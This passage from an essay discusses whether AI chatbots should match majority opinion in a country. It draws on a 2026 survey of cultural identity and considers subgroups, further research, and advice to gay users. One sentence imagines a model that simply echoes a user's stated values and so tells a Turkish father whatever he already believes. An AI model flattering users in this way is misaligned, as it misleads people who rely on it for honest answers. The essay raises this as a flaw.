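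People also don't always see their country as the most important part of their culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), by van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked which three of 19 identities mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice (48%), ahead of family (39%) and nationality (36%). In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and only 27% chose nationality. "Religion or tradition" is a broad option that was bound to attract many people, and all the Nigerian respondents were under 35 and answered in English. Even so, a developer who tries to match "Nigerian opinion" may have chosen a group that many Nigerians consider less important to their culture than their ethnicity or tribe.

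Smaller groups aren't a complete solution. A survey of 1,200 people may include only a few dozen young Muslim women with degrees, so any estimate of their opinions would be imprecise. A model could instead follow the values a user describes. That would suit the Muslim in Sweden, but the model would also tell the Turkish father whatever he already believes.

### What more data could settle

Better surveys could show what Turks of different ages and faiths think, and whether models describe their views accurately. Researchers could also ask people in many countries, in their own languages, whether they want a chatbot to share the majority's opinions, explain several views or avoid the subject. Experiments could test whether a model's replies change people's minds. If the replies have little effect, there would be less reason to worry that foreign companies are spreading their values.

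Surveys can't establish whether the majority's view of gay people should determine the advice a model gives a gay user. More data might show that 75% of a country disapproves of homosexuality rather than 85%, but the developer would still have to decide whether that number should affect the reply. People who consider homosexuality a matter of equal rights and people who consider it an open moral question could accept the same figures and still disagree about what the model should tell the user.
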